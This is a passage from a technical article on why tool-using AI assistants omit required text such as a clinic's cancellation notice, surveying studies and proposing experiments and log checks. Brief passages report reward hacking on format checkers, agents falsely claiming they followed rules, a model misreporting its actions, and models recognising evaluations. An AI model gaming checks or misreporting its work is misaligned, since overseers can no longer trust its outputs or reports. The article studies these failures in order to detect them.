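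Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, provide the best measurements. They trained four models on mathematics problems, then tested them on 420 problems that came with one to three format rules, such as ending with an exact phrase. They compared training on another model's worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. A third version also gave a small reward for including the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. The table shows the percentage of individual rules each model followed.

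| Model | Before training | Worked solutions | Reward for correct answers | With added format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.3 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.5 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers reduced compliance in all four models, by between 0.9 and 5.9 points. The smaller drops could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B satisfied every rule on 42 of the 420 problems before this training and on 40 afterwards. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 problems to 44, is less likely to be due to chance.

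Training on worked solutions did more damage in every case, although it involves no reward. This suggests that the damage can come from any further training that leaves out format rules, not just from rewarding success. The training problems were ordinary mathematics, so rules could not have made them harder. The first route, gradual weakening, is therefore the more likely one here.

The added format reward restored most or all of the lost compliance in the two general-purpose models, though it made them less accurate at mathematics. It didn't help the two specialised ones.

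The length of the model's output mattered too. Fu and colleagues trained another small model, which had followed 36.6% of the rules, to give correct answers under different length limits. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 39.9%, but mathematical accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 34.1% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The training rewarded correct answers in both cases, so some of the loss of compliance may come from longer reasoning, which would be a form of explanation one because it puts more text between the rule and the answer.

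All of these models were small and already poor at following rules, and none used tools. For tool-using agents, the evidence is mostly a developer's statement. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, says that without specific training in instruction following, reinforcement learning tends to make models forget rules in the system prompt, including rules about output format. The developers added such rules to their training tasks and report that the models then followed more rules and solved more coding problems, but they give no figures for either claim. No known study has trained an agent only on task success and then counted the required elements missing from its final responses.

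Reinforcement learning can also improve compliance when the reward measures it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that checks each format rule with a separate program and adds up the results, so following a rule like the clinic's could earn its own points. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined programs with a language-model judge and trained two models on about 22,000 examples. Both models improved on several instruction-following benchmarks, including on kinds of rules that were not in their training data, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

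Rewarding only the format creates the opposite problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly released models trained this way satisfied more rules but gave worse answers. Leading models could get full marks on such checks with replies that had little content. Adding a second reward, based on the probability a language model assigns to the response, largely prevented the loss of quality. Without something similar, a model trained on the clinic's checker could learn to give every patient the cancellation notice and the reference number without saying when the appointment is.

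## Explanation four: the instruction was unclear or had competition

The explanations so far assume that the rule was clear and the model failed to follow it. But some omissions may result from a reasonable reading of a vague rule. In other cases the rule is clear, but the same reply has to meet other demands that make the rule harder to follow.

### What "every response" covers

An instruction's scope is the set of texts it applies to. In a chatbot without tools, each user message gets one reply, so the scope is usually clear. A tool-using assistant may write a sentence to the user, then the arguments of a tool call, then the final response. A rule about "every response" could apply to any of them.

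In Anthropic's interface, everything the model returns to the harness is a response, even if it contains only a tool call. OpenAI's interface can label a message to the user as "commentary" or "final_answer", so developers can use the label to specify which text needs the notice.

The table compares three ways the clinic could have worded its rule. To keep it simple, the wordings leave out the reference number.

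| Step | "End every response with the cancellation notice" | "When you book an appointment, give the patient the cancellation notice" | "After a confirmed booking, end your final message to the patient with the cancellation notice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the tool call | Notice required, if "response" has Anthropic's meaning | Notice optional, but enough to satisfy the rule | No notice required |
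| Arguments of the tool call | Unclear | No notice required | No notice required |
| Final response, booking confirmed | Notice required | Notice required, unless the model has already given it | Notice required |
| Final response, booking failed | Notice required | No notice required | No notice required |

The "every response" wording also covers responses that include a tool call. Such a response normally ends with the call, so the model can end it with the notice only by writing the notice into the call's arguments, perhaps in a comments field. If the model also had to include the reference number, it couldn't comply at that step, because the number wouldn't exist yet.

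Only the "when you book" wording could justify leaving the notice out after a confirmed booking. The model might write "I'll book that now. To cancel, call us at least 24 hours ahead" before calling the tool, which would make "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3" a complete final response. The patient could still miss the notice, because some applications hide the earlier text. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model that its commentary collapses when the final answer appears, so the final answer must make sense on its own.

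An engineer could recognise this case by finding the notice earlier in the log. It doesn't appear earlier in the clinic's log, because the model's first response was only a tool call with the day and time. The clinic's real rule also covers "every booking reply", and "Done, you're booked" is hard to read as anything but a booking reply.

### A disclaimer in the calendar

When an instruction's scope is vague, the assistant can also put required text where nobody wants it. The tianpan.co blog post *The Legal Disclaimer That Leaked From The Answer Into The Tool Call* describes an assistant told to append a legal disclaimer to every response on a regulated subject. Three weeks later, a user complained that the disclaimer was in a calendar event's description, ahead of the contract summary that belonged there.

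The post attributes the error to the prompt, which never distinguished the answer to the user from the text in a tool call. The model applied its rule too widely, which is the opposite of the clinic's failure. The post includes no company name or logs, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. Scope also doesn't explain why the disclaimer came at the start of the description when the rule was to append it.

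Other models may apply a rule too narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another unless the prompt tells it to, especially at lower effort settings. Anthropic advises developers to state the scope, for example by asking for a format in every section, not just the first. If a patient moved an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, a model that reads instructions literally could treat this as a change rather than a booking and leave out the notice. The clinic would probably call that an omission, but its rule doesn't mention changes.

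### Mittal's 187 failures

An appendix to Mittal's study has the best evidence on how often scope is to blame. The study added a second task to prompts that contained a formatting rule. Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model got the added task right but broke a rule it had followed without that task. The table shows how Mittal sorted these replies, with a published example of each type where there is one.

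| What the model did | Replies | Instruction in the example | Reply in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the rule when the task changed | 55 | Rewrite a sentence, with no commas "in your response" | No commas in the sentence, two in the arithmetic |
| Abandoned a structure at the second task | 51 | Name exactly three dog names as bullet points | Three names, then a list of four items in the arithmetic |
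| Wrote the ending partway through and carried on | 44 | Finish a song with "Peace!" and no words after it | The song ended correctly, then a news summary followed |
| Applied the rule to one section | 19 | Put quotation marks around the "entire response" | Marks around the speech, with the trivia answer outside them |
| Missed required content or a length limit | 18 | – | – |

The reply with the dog names doesn't look like a failure. The instruction was about names, and the model gave three names as bullet points. The checker counted every list item in the reply, found seven, and failed it. The song is nearly as easy to defend, because the instruction was about how to finish it.

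The other examples are harder to explain by unclear wording. "In your response" could mean the response to the rewriting request, since the arithmetic problem came afterwards, but most people would apply it to everything. "Entire response" is even less ambiguous. In another reply from the group of 55, Llama had to answer a trivia question entirely in capitals and wrote "Binnacle" twice with only its first letter capitalised. That prompt contained only one task, so ambiguity about which part the rule covered can't explain the mistake.

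If every reply resembled the table's example of its type, 95 of the 187 (51%) would reflect a defensible reading of the instruction's scope and 74 (40%) would reflect a debatable one. In the remaining 18 (10%), required content was missing or the length was wrong. Some of those could also be scope problems, because a second task adds words to a reply with a word limit.

These proportions are rough, because one example can't represent 51 replies and the same prompts recur across runs. The song prompt, for example, produced the same failure in all three runs. Still, in most of these failures the model followed the rule in one part of the reply and not in another, so "forgetting" doesn't describe them well. The clinic's reply would belong with the 18, because it had one task and left out the notice entirely.

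### Clear rules that models still break

If unclear scope were the whole explanation, models would follow rules whose scope was explicit. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in *ScopeIF*. They describe a rule by its scope (the part of the response it governs), its target (what to measure there) and its range (the values allowed). In "the last sentence of every paragraph must contain at most 12 words", the scope is the last sentence of every paragraph, the target is word count and the range is 0 to 12.

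They generated instructions with about five such rules each, and used language models to discard any that were ambiguous, contradictory or unreasonable. On 1,000 test instructions, the best of the large models, Seed-2.0-Pro, followed 69.5% of the rules and followed every rule in 21.8% of the instructions. GPT-4.1 followed 53.1%of the rules.

How well models followed a rule also depended on its scope. Before any extra training, two small Qwen3 models did best on rules that covered the whole response. They did much worse on rules for one position, for every unit of a kind or for units that met a condition. They did worst when the prompt nested one scope inside another, as in a rule for the last sentence of every paragraph. The clinic's rule has a similar structure, since it applies at the end of replies that confirm a booking. An agent also has to decide which of its responses the rule covers,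 which these single-response tests don't measure.

A language model might miss an ambiguity that causes errors in other models, so the filter could have let some unclear rules through. But human annotators also judged replies to 500 of the test instructions. Two people checked each rule independently, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They found violations in 1,843 of 5,350 cases, or 34%.

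Training also improved rule-following without any change to the rules' wording. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for following scoped rules, with partial credit for near misses, which raised Qwen3-8B's score on the test rules from 43.8% to 64.9%. The same language model judged replies in training and in the test, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. But the share of IFBench prompts with every rule satisfied also rose, from 31.0% to 53.7%, and the judge's preferences can't explain that gain because programs score IFBench.

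Training might have taught the model how developers usually mean such rules, in which case scope would be part of the problem after all. Qi and colleagues' experiment with conditional rules suggests how much scope matters. In more than 30% of the failures, the models had misjudged whether the rule applied. Clearer wording would help in those cases, but many omissions would probably remain.

### Several rules at once

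A model can still break a clear rule when the prompt contains other rules. Mittal tested this by asking for a short paragraph on a neutral topic with one, two, three or five formatting rules, drawn from 11 types. Some prompts also included arithmetic problems. A reply passed only if it followed every rule in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed.

| Rules | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | o4-mini, three problems added | DeepSeek-V3.1, three problems added | Llama 3.3 70B, three problems added |
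|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 95.0 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

Some decline is expected, because each extra rule is another chance to fail. But o4-mini's drop without arithmetic is much steeper. Its 97.4% pass rate with three rules implies that it followed each one about 99% of the time. At that rate, 96% of replies with five rules should have passed, but only 55% did. DeepSeek's pass rate fell from 100% to 65%, while Llama's didn't fall. Each figure comes from about 20 replies in a single run, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

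Two of the models may have reached a limit on how many rules they can handle, or particular rules may clash. Three rules make three pairs and five make ten, so longer lists are more likely to contain a bad combination. Mittal tested four pairs that seemed likely to clash and compared them with ordinary pairs. Combining a word limit with a fixed number of bullet points lowered the pass rate in all three models, by 15 to 22 points. But combining a postscript with quotation marks around the whole response raised it in all three, by 2 to 23 points.

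Competition affected some kinds of rules more than others. With several rules in the prompt, no model broke a ban on commas. A rule to include certain keywords is closer to the clinic's reference number. o4-mini followed that rule only 76.7% of the time, compared with 95.6% for DeepSeek and 100% for Llama.

A general reminder to follow all the instructions had no consistent effect. With five rules, it lowered DeepSeek's pass rate by 30 points when there was one arithmetic problem and raised it by 30 when there were three. Each comparison used ten prompts per condition, so a 30-point change is a difference of only three replies.

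### When the reply's format blocks the tool

Requirements on the reply can also interfere with the tool call itself. Developers often need replies in JSON that fits a schema (a fixed list of fields). In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave seven models a sales inquiry to analyse and told them to search the web and a knowledge base first.

When the tools were available without a schema, all seven models used them in every run. When the researchers also enforced a schema, GPT-5.4-mini still used them every time, but the other six (four Qwen models, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super) never did. Those six are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. With the schema alone, they produced valid JSON in 80% to 100% of runs. The main comparison used one prompt, repeated five times per condition, but more than 200 further queries to one of the Qwen models gave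 the same result.

The models didn't call the tool because the way the format was enforced made it impossible. The software that ran them blocked every token that would break the schema, including the marker that opens a tool call. That marker's probability was zero, however highly the model scored it. This is why a setting that makes tool use compulsory had no effect, and neither did training on 6,000 examples. In some replies, the model wrote in one of the fields that it needed to search.

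Li and colleagues traced this mechanism only for one serving program and Qwen's tool-call format, but it is a likely cause in the other models too. They also suggest that models may prioritize the schema over the tool, but the block on tool calls hides what the models would otherwise have done.

The remedy was to split the work into two stages. The model first calls tools without having to follow the schema, then writes the reply under the schema, with the tool results in its context and no tools available. Tool use rose from 0% to 100%, and every reply was still valid JSON. This requires an extra request to the model and more text to process.

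The study is weak evidence that demands compete inside a model, because the conflict was in the surrounding software. It does suggest another fault to rule out. If the clinic enforced a schema with fields only for the day, the time and the reference number, the model would have nowhere to write the cancellation sentence. The clinic's assistant replies in free text, so a schema didn't cause the omission.

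*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) also separated tool use from the reply, in 6,400 trials with ten models. The model wrote YES or NO beside the name of each tool in plain text, and a later step produced the reply. Models chose exactly the right tools in 87.5% of trials, compared with 69.1% when they used ordinary structured tool calls. The new version also told the model to think first, so the gain could come from that instruction, the plain text or the separate step.

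That experiment scored tool choice, not replies. Splitting the work into separate stages also helped Liu and colleagues' models produce the workflow graphs they had been omitting, but no known study has tested whether the same split would restore a missing closing line.

### Pressure to be brief

The clinic's assistant had one easy booking and one rule about its reply, so it probably didn't drop the rule because it had too many to follow. A tendency toward brevity is more likely to have competed with the rule. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that recent Claude models may skip their summaries after tool calls unless the prompt asks for them. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models and advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to it.

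An instruction to keep replies short doesn't contradict the clinic's rule, since a reply can be short and still include the notice. But it favours replies that stop early, and "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3." satisfies it without the notice. If the clinic wrote the instruction to restrain a wordier model, it could lead a newer one to drop the notice. Neither company reports how often keeping replies short leads a model to omit something the developer required.

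## Which evidence separates the explanations

All four explanations can account for a missing closing notice, so only results on which their predictions differ can help separate them. No published result shows conclusively which one is correct, but a few make some of the explanations less likely.

### Which rules fail

The two studies with the most detail on rule types seem to contradict each other. Mittal found that in single replies, when the prompt included a second task, compliance fell most for rules about how the reply should end and only a little for prohibitions. Gamage found that in long conversations with tools, compliance with prohibitions declined over time while compliance with requirements held steady.

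The two studies disagree much less when compared rule by rule. Both banned particular words, and models mostly obeyed. None of Mittal's models did worse on the word ban when an arithmetic problem was added. Gamage recorded each rule separately for four models, which obeyed a ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of replies at every length, and bans on headings and the first person in at least 87%.

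Among the prohibitions, compliance fell most for the ban on bullet points. Without added tools, it dropped from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25 in Mistral Large 3, and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5. Mistral also broke a ban on code blocks more often as the conversation went on. Mittal didn't test either ban. Her prohibitions also look less robust if they include the rule to write only in capitals, which is in effect a ban on lowercase letters. Compliance with that rule fell by 17 points in two models and 22 in the third. In o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the drop was at least as large as the one for an exact closing phrase, although 17 points is only one prompt in six.

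Bullet points may be hard to suppress partly because models use them so readily, but that can't be the whole reason. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, gave a Qwen model 637 Korean prompts with no system prompt, and 97.3% of the replies contained bullet points and 85.1% headings. Although headings were also common, the ban on them held in Gamage's trials.

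The number of turns also matters because a model writing a single reply has no earlier replies to imitate. Imitation could therefore make a model appear to follow requirements more reliably in a conversation than in a single reply. Dilution also predicts that the model will follow the ban on bullet points less reliably as text accumulates, so the contrast between the two studies doesn't favour either account.

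### The closing tag

Gamage's data allow a sharper comparison between the three requirements scored on the same reply: the "STATUS:" header, the incident number and the closing tag, "[AUDIT-OK]". The table shows the percentage of Qwen 3.5's replies that followed each rule. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

| Turn scored | Opening header | Incident number | Closing tag | No bullet points | Closing tag, 20 tools added |
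|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 60 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 37 | 20 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 27 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 10 | 37 |

This result is easy to miss because the paper's headline is that requirements persist. The claimed compliance of at least 93% applies only to the header and the incident number, and it is wrong even for those with Nemotron 120B at turn 5. Qwen dropped the closing tag nearly as often as it broke the ban on bullet points. Without added tools, its compliance averaged 38% for the tag and 31% for the ban.

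Nemotron also did worse on the tag than on the header, by an average of 16 points without the added tools and 29 points with them. Mistral and Gemma 4 31B had no comparable gap.

Dilution doesn't explain Qwen's results well. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell at every step, as dilution predicts. But the tag was already missing from more than half of the replies at turn 5, and its use didn't decline steadily after that. The added tools made a large difference at turn 5 and none at turn 16. A growing context may have made the problem worse, but something else must have caused most of the early failures.

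Unclear scope doesn't explain the omissions either, because the header rule also said "every response" and Qwen always followed it. Competition between eight rules could make a model drop one, but it doesn't explain why Qwen kept dropping the last one.

The remaining explanations are that Qwen forgot a step left for the end or that it ended its turn too early. Under either explanation, an instruction to add a closing line would fail more often than one to add an opening line. Varying the difficulty of the task could have distinguished the two, but Gamage didn't do this.

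A limit on output length could also have cut off the scored reply, a long incident report, before the tag. That would leave the header and the incident number intact, which is what happened. Gamage doesn't report an output limit or say how many replies reached one. The checker accepts the incident number anywhere but requires the tag to be the last thing in the reply, so a tag in bold type or one followed by another sentence would fail.

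Every compliant reply visibly contained the tag, because the study's checker passed a reply only if the tag's literal text appeared at the end. This contradicts Gamage's suggestion that the tag was unstable because it "produces no visible trace in output", unlike the header and the number, which the model can copy from its earlier replies. Mistral and Gemma also kept the tag in nearly all their replies, which would be surprising if models could not copy it from earlier replies as they can the header.

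The released trial data could help separate the explanations, because Gamage recorded compliance at every turn from the third onwards. If imitation was responsible, some conversations should have the tag in nearly every reply and others in almost none. If Qwen risked stopping early separately on each reply, the tag should come and go within a conversation. If the tag is missing only from the long report, load or an output limit becomes more likely. The sample is less varied than one might expect from 30 trials per figure, because all the trials followed one script at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

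### Where the rule sits

If a rule loses influence as more text follows it, moving it closer to the reply should help. Huang and colleagues tested placement in an experiment separate from their main benchmark. In 916 runs, they gave nine older models two conflicting rules in different places. They used four pairs of rules and swapped the rules' places in half of the runs, so that a preference for one rule's content would not look like a preference for a location.

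The places where a rule could appear were ranked by how often the rule there won, with 1 as the best possible rank. System prompts, project files and user instructions tied at 2.22, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions (instructions for reusable procedures) at 4.56. Of the 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. Under the statistical model fitted to those runs, a rule in the system prompt would beat one in a tool description about 75% of the time.

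The user's instruction came last in the context but did not rank alone at the top, which counts against a simple version of explanation one, in which nearness to the reply alone decides which rule the model follows. The ordering held when the researchers left out any one model or any one pair of rules, but only six of the nine models showed exactly that order individually.

In the experiment, an agent that ignored one rule was following a conflicting one, so the results don't measure forgetting. The clinic's assistant had no conflicting instruction to follow. In Huang and colleagues' main benchmark, agents followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts, the reverse of the order in the conflict test. The rules in the two places were different, so this isn't a fair test of placement, but agents don't necessarily overlook the rules in one place just because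 they favor the other when rules conflict.

In a much larger study of conflicting rules, *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. They found that position had a large effect, but its direction varied. When two conflicting rules shared a message, models followed the one listed first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the rules were in separate messages, models followed the earlier one only 23% to 63% of the time.

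The model family mattered too. Qwen 3 models followed a rule in the system message over a later one in 6% to 17% of conflicts. The two gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, did so in 63% and 76%. Attention therefore doesn't give later text a fixed advantage. Laddha and colleagues also found that at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a reply that does neither, like the clinic's, isn't evidence that no conflict existed.

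Other studies changed where an instruction appeared without adding a competing one, and the effects ranged from small to very large. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how to carry out a task. Placement accounted for about 9% of the variation across 192 sessions, and the content of the instruction mattered about four times as much. In *Experience Rot* (2026), moving an instruction from the system prompt to the task message raised the success rate of agents with outdated experience of a tool from 29% to 99%. It also raised the share of runs in which they looked up current information before acting from 4% to 100%.

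That gain fits dilution, because the instruction moved closer to the work. But the instruction also became part of the request, so the agents may have treated it as part of the task rather than background policy.

A test by Wang and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In an agent harness, gpt-oss-120b followed a user's side constraint 73.4% of the time when it was somewhere in the full conversation, and 99.7% of the time when the researchers replaced the conversation with a summary followed by the constraint. This both shortened the context and made the constraint more prominent, and either change could have helped. All four explanations predict that restating a rule just before the reply will help, because it could also cue a forgotten step, make the required text more likely than the end of the turn, or clarify what the rule covers.

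### Success or any tool call

To find out whether success matters, researchers would have to give a model the same question and the same rule about its reply, sometimes with a successful tool call and sometimes without one. No known study has done this.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) has most of what is needed to compare how well models follow formatting instructions with and without a tool call. Of its 1,000 tasks, 750 need a tool and 250 don't, and the system prompt in each domain specifies a format for the final response. But the scores cover whether the model called the tool, ignored its result or invented information, not whether it followed the format. Rescoring the answers for format wouldn't give a clean test, because the two groups contain different questions.

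*Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) compared compliance with and without tools, and found that tools improved it. The requirements were properties of the antibody that the tools could measure, so the models could check their work. The clinic's booking tool can't check whether a reply includes the cancellation notice.

Sethi and colleagues compared valid tool results with failed ones. They forced the model to make the call each time so that its decision to use a tool couldn't affect the comparison. This design would work well for testing omissions, but they measured invented values rather than missing text.

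A successful call might also cause omissions indirectly, by shortening the reply. Han trained the Qwen model to write more briefly, which cut the median reply from at least 1,329 characters to 152. In replies about investments, the share of expected disclosures that the model included, such as a warning that customers could lose their money, fell by about 22 percentage points. When Han told both versions how long their replies should be, the gap between them shrank to 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters and was indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200.

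So most of the loss came with the shorter replies. A third version, trained to give disclosures, had a disclosure rate 60 to 82 points higher than the original's at the same assigned lengths, so even short replies had room for them. This gives some support to explanation three, that a short confirmation looks like a finished reply. However, the models had no instructions to give disclosures and used no tools. Han also notes that one can't confirm from the logs which version of the model produced the disclosure results.

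### Five arms and what they would show

The missing experiment could use a simple question, such as "When is my appointment?", and a rule to end the final reply to the patient with "In an emergency, call an ambulance." The clinic's cancellation notice wouldn't do, because it makes little sense when the assistant can't find an appointment. The rule has to apply equally in every arm:

- Answer supplied: the appointment record is in the patient's message, and the model answers without a tool.
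- Successful call: the same record arrives as a tool result.
- Failed call: the tool returns an error.
- Matched filler: the record is in the patient's message, along with enough other text to equal the length of the successful call.
- Successful call plus reminder: the harness repeats the rule after the tool result.

The tool results should be about 1,000 tokens long, because a 60-token record would hardly dilute anything. The filler should be about appointments, since Gamage found that task-related tool descriptions did more damage than longer, unrelated ones.

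The harness should write the tool calls itself, so that the model produces only the final response. It should also list the same tool in every arm, because *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that an unnecessary tool can stop models from answering questions they could otherwise answer, even if they never call it.

The table shows the compliance that each explanation predicts, relative to the arm with the answer supplied.

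| Arm | One: growing context | Two: load | Three: turn seems finished | Four: unclear scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful call | Lower | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Failed call | Lower | Same | Same | Lower |
| Matched filler | Lower | Same | Same | Same |
| Successful call plus reminder | Mostly restored | Same or higher | Partly restored | Mostly restored |

If the growing context causes the drop, any 1,000 added tokens should lower compliance by a similar amount. If the model treats success as the end of the job, only the successful call should lower compliance, because an error still needs explaining. If the rule's scope is unclear, compliance should fall after both successful and failed calls, since only those arms contain more than one response for the rule to cover. Clarifying the rule should then remove the difference between those arms and the others. The reminder arm would show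 how well a reminder restores compliance, but would do little to identify the cause.

Explanation two predicts little difference between the arms because the question is equally easy in all of them. To test it, researchers would need a harder question that requires the model to reconcile several calendars described in the same amount of text. If load is the cause, compliance should fall in every arm.

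The predictions for explanation three assume that the habit is specific to successful tool results. If the model stops after any short answer, compliance would also be low in the arms with the answer supplied and with filler, and higher only after the failed call. An instruction to be brief could produce the same pattern by competing with the secondary instruction. Recording the length of each reply would help distinguish these causes, as would rerunning the experiment without the brevity instruction.

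A reply cut off by the output limit can lose a disclosure that the model was about to write, so Han set a generous limit and confirmed that no reply in the length experiment had reached it. The checker should distinguish a missing line from a misplaced one, which Mittal's "terminal omission" category did not do.

With an open-weight model, researchers could also test directly for early stopping. When a reply is about to end without the required line, the software would block the end-of-turn token once so the model continues. If the next words were "In an emergency", the rule was still influencing the model, but the model had been about to stop before following it. If the model wrote "See you then!" and blocking the token again still didn't produce the line, a weakened or misunderstood rule would be more likely.

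### How many replies the experiment needs

Suppose compliance is 90% with the answer supplied and 80% after a successful call. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of replies in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

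The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. Each arm therefore needs about 200 replies, or about 1,000 per model for all five arms. Each of Gamage's percentages is based on 30 replies, and with 30 per arm the test would detect this difference only about 19% of the time.

Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 680 replies per arm. Comparing the successful call with each of the other four arms also increases the chance of a false positive. A standard correction divides the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the number of replies needed to detect the 10-point drop from about 200 per arm to 280.

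The predictions of "same" are harder to confirm, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. If two arms each had 90% compliance in 200 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 3 points would take nearly 770 replies per arm.

These numbers are also valid only if the replies are independent. Two hundred repeats of one question at temperature 0 would mostly measure how the model handles that question. The researchers should instead write 200 different questions and use each one in all five arms, which would also let them compare the arms question by question.

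## How deployed systems detect and correct the omission

The clinic can act before anyone runs that experiment, because some remedies work whatever the cause. It can also count the missing notices in its own logs. It has to check for them deliberately, because the system will otherwise seem to work normally.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

Monitoring software usually records errors, delays and failed requests. None of these occur when the assistant writes "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3" and leaves out the notice. The omission could continue for a month while the clinic's dashboard showed a 100% success rate.

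Patients are unlikely to complain, so the clinic might first hear of the problem from someone who cancelled too late and is disputing the charge.

Asking the assistant whether it followed the rules can't replace checking, because the agents in HANDBOOK.md nearly always said they had. OpenAI found a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra and dropped its planned October 2026 release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on communicating its actions, among other things.

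Tests before launch can also overstate compliance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown that this affects closing lines, but it is a reason to measure compliance on real bookings as well as test ones.

### Counting missing notices in the logs

The engineer first selects the replies the rule applied to. For the clinic, these are the final responses in turns where the booking tool returned "created". Searching for the word "booked" instead would miss some confirmations and include replies such as "Tuesday is fully booked."

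Some replies look like confirmations but come before any booking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A reply such as "Shall I book Tuesday at 3?" needs no cancellation notice, and counting it as an omission would overstate how often the assistant drops the instruction.

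Next, the engineer runs the checker on the raw text of each reply. The checker should ignore differences in line breaks and apostrophes, record the results for the sentence and the reference number separately, and distinguish a missing sentence from one that is reworded or in the wrong place.

To find out whether omissions are more common after a tool call, the clinic needs a rule that also covers replies made without a tool call. Suppose it requires the cancellation sentence in every reply about appointments, including answers to questions such as "How long is a first visit?" Suppose the logs then show the sentence missing from 80 of 1,000 booking replies and 10 of 500 other replies.

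The omission rates are 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) = 0.0106

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9 to 8.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats the replies as independent. If a few long conversations produced most of the missing notices, the real uncertainty is larger, and the engineer should compare conversations instead of replies.

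Even a small error rate in the checker can distort these counts. If it wrongly failed 2% of the replies that did include the sentence, it would produce about ten false reports in the second group, enough to account for every omission reported there. Among the bookings, only about 61 of the 80 reported omissions would be real. Someone can read all 90 flagged replies, and should also read a random sample of the replies that passed. Even if all 100 replies in such a sample are correct, up to about 3% of the passing replies could still be wrong, or about 28 bookings.

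### Why the gap may not come from the tool call

Besides including a tool call, booking conversations tend to be longer than the others, because the patient and the assistant have to agree on a time. They can also be harder, because the assistant may have to work around several constraints. Either difference could raise the omission rate.

The engineer can check for an effect of length by making the comparison separately for short conversations and for long ones, meaning those with more than six messages. The table shows two ways the same totals could break down. Each entry gives the number of replies without the notice.

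| Conversation | Bookings, case A | Other replies, case A | Bookings, case B | Other replies, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 of 200 | 0 of 400 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 7 of 400 (1.8%) |
| Long | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 72 of 800 (9%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| All | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

In case A, the assistant omits the notice equally often with and without a tool call in conversations of similar length. The overall gap arises because 80% of the booking conversations are long, compared with 20% of the others. In case B, the gap persists at both lengths. It averages 5.25 points over the mix of short and long bookings, so length accounts for very little of the gap.

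Difficulty is harder to measure, because the second group by definition has no tool calls to count. Someone who hasn't seen the assistant's replies could instead count the conditions each patient set, such as a particular doctor or a time after work. But dividing the replies by both length and difficulty would leave little data in each category, since the second group has only ten omissions to spread across four categories.

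Even if a gap remains after all of this, it would only be a reason to suspect the tool call, because the patient's question determined whether the assistant used the tool. A question about first visits invites a different sort of reply from a request for an appointment on Tuesday at 3.

### When summarising removed the rule

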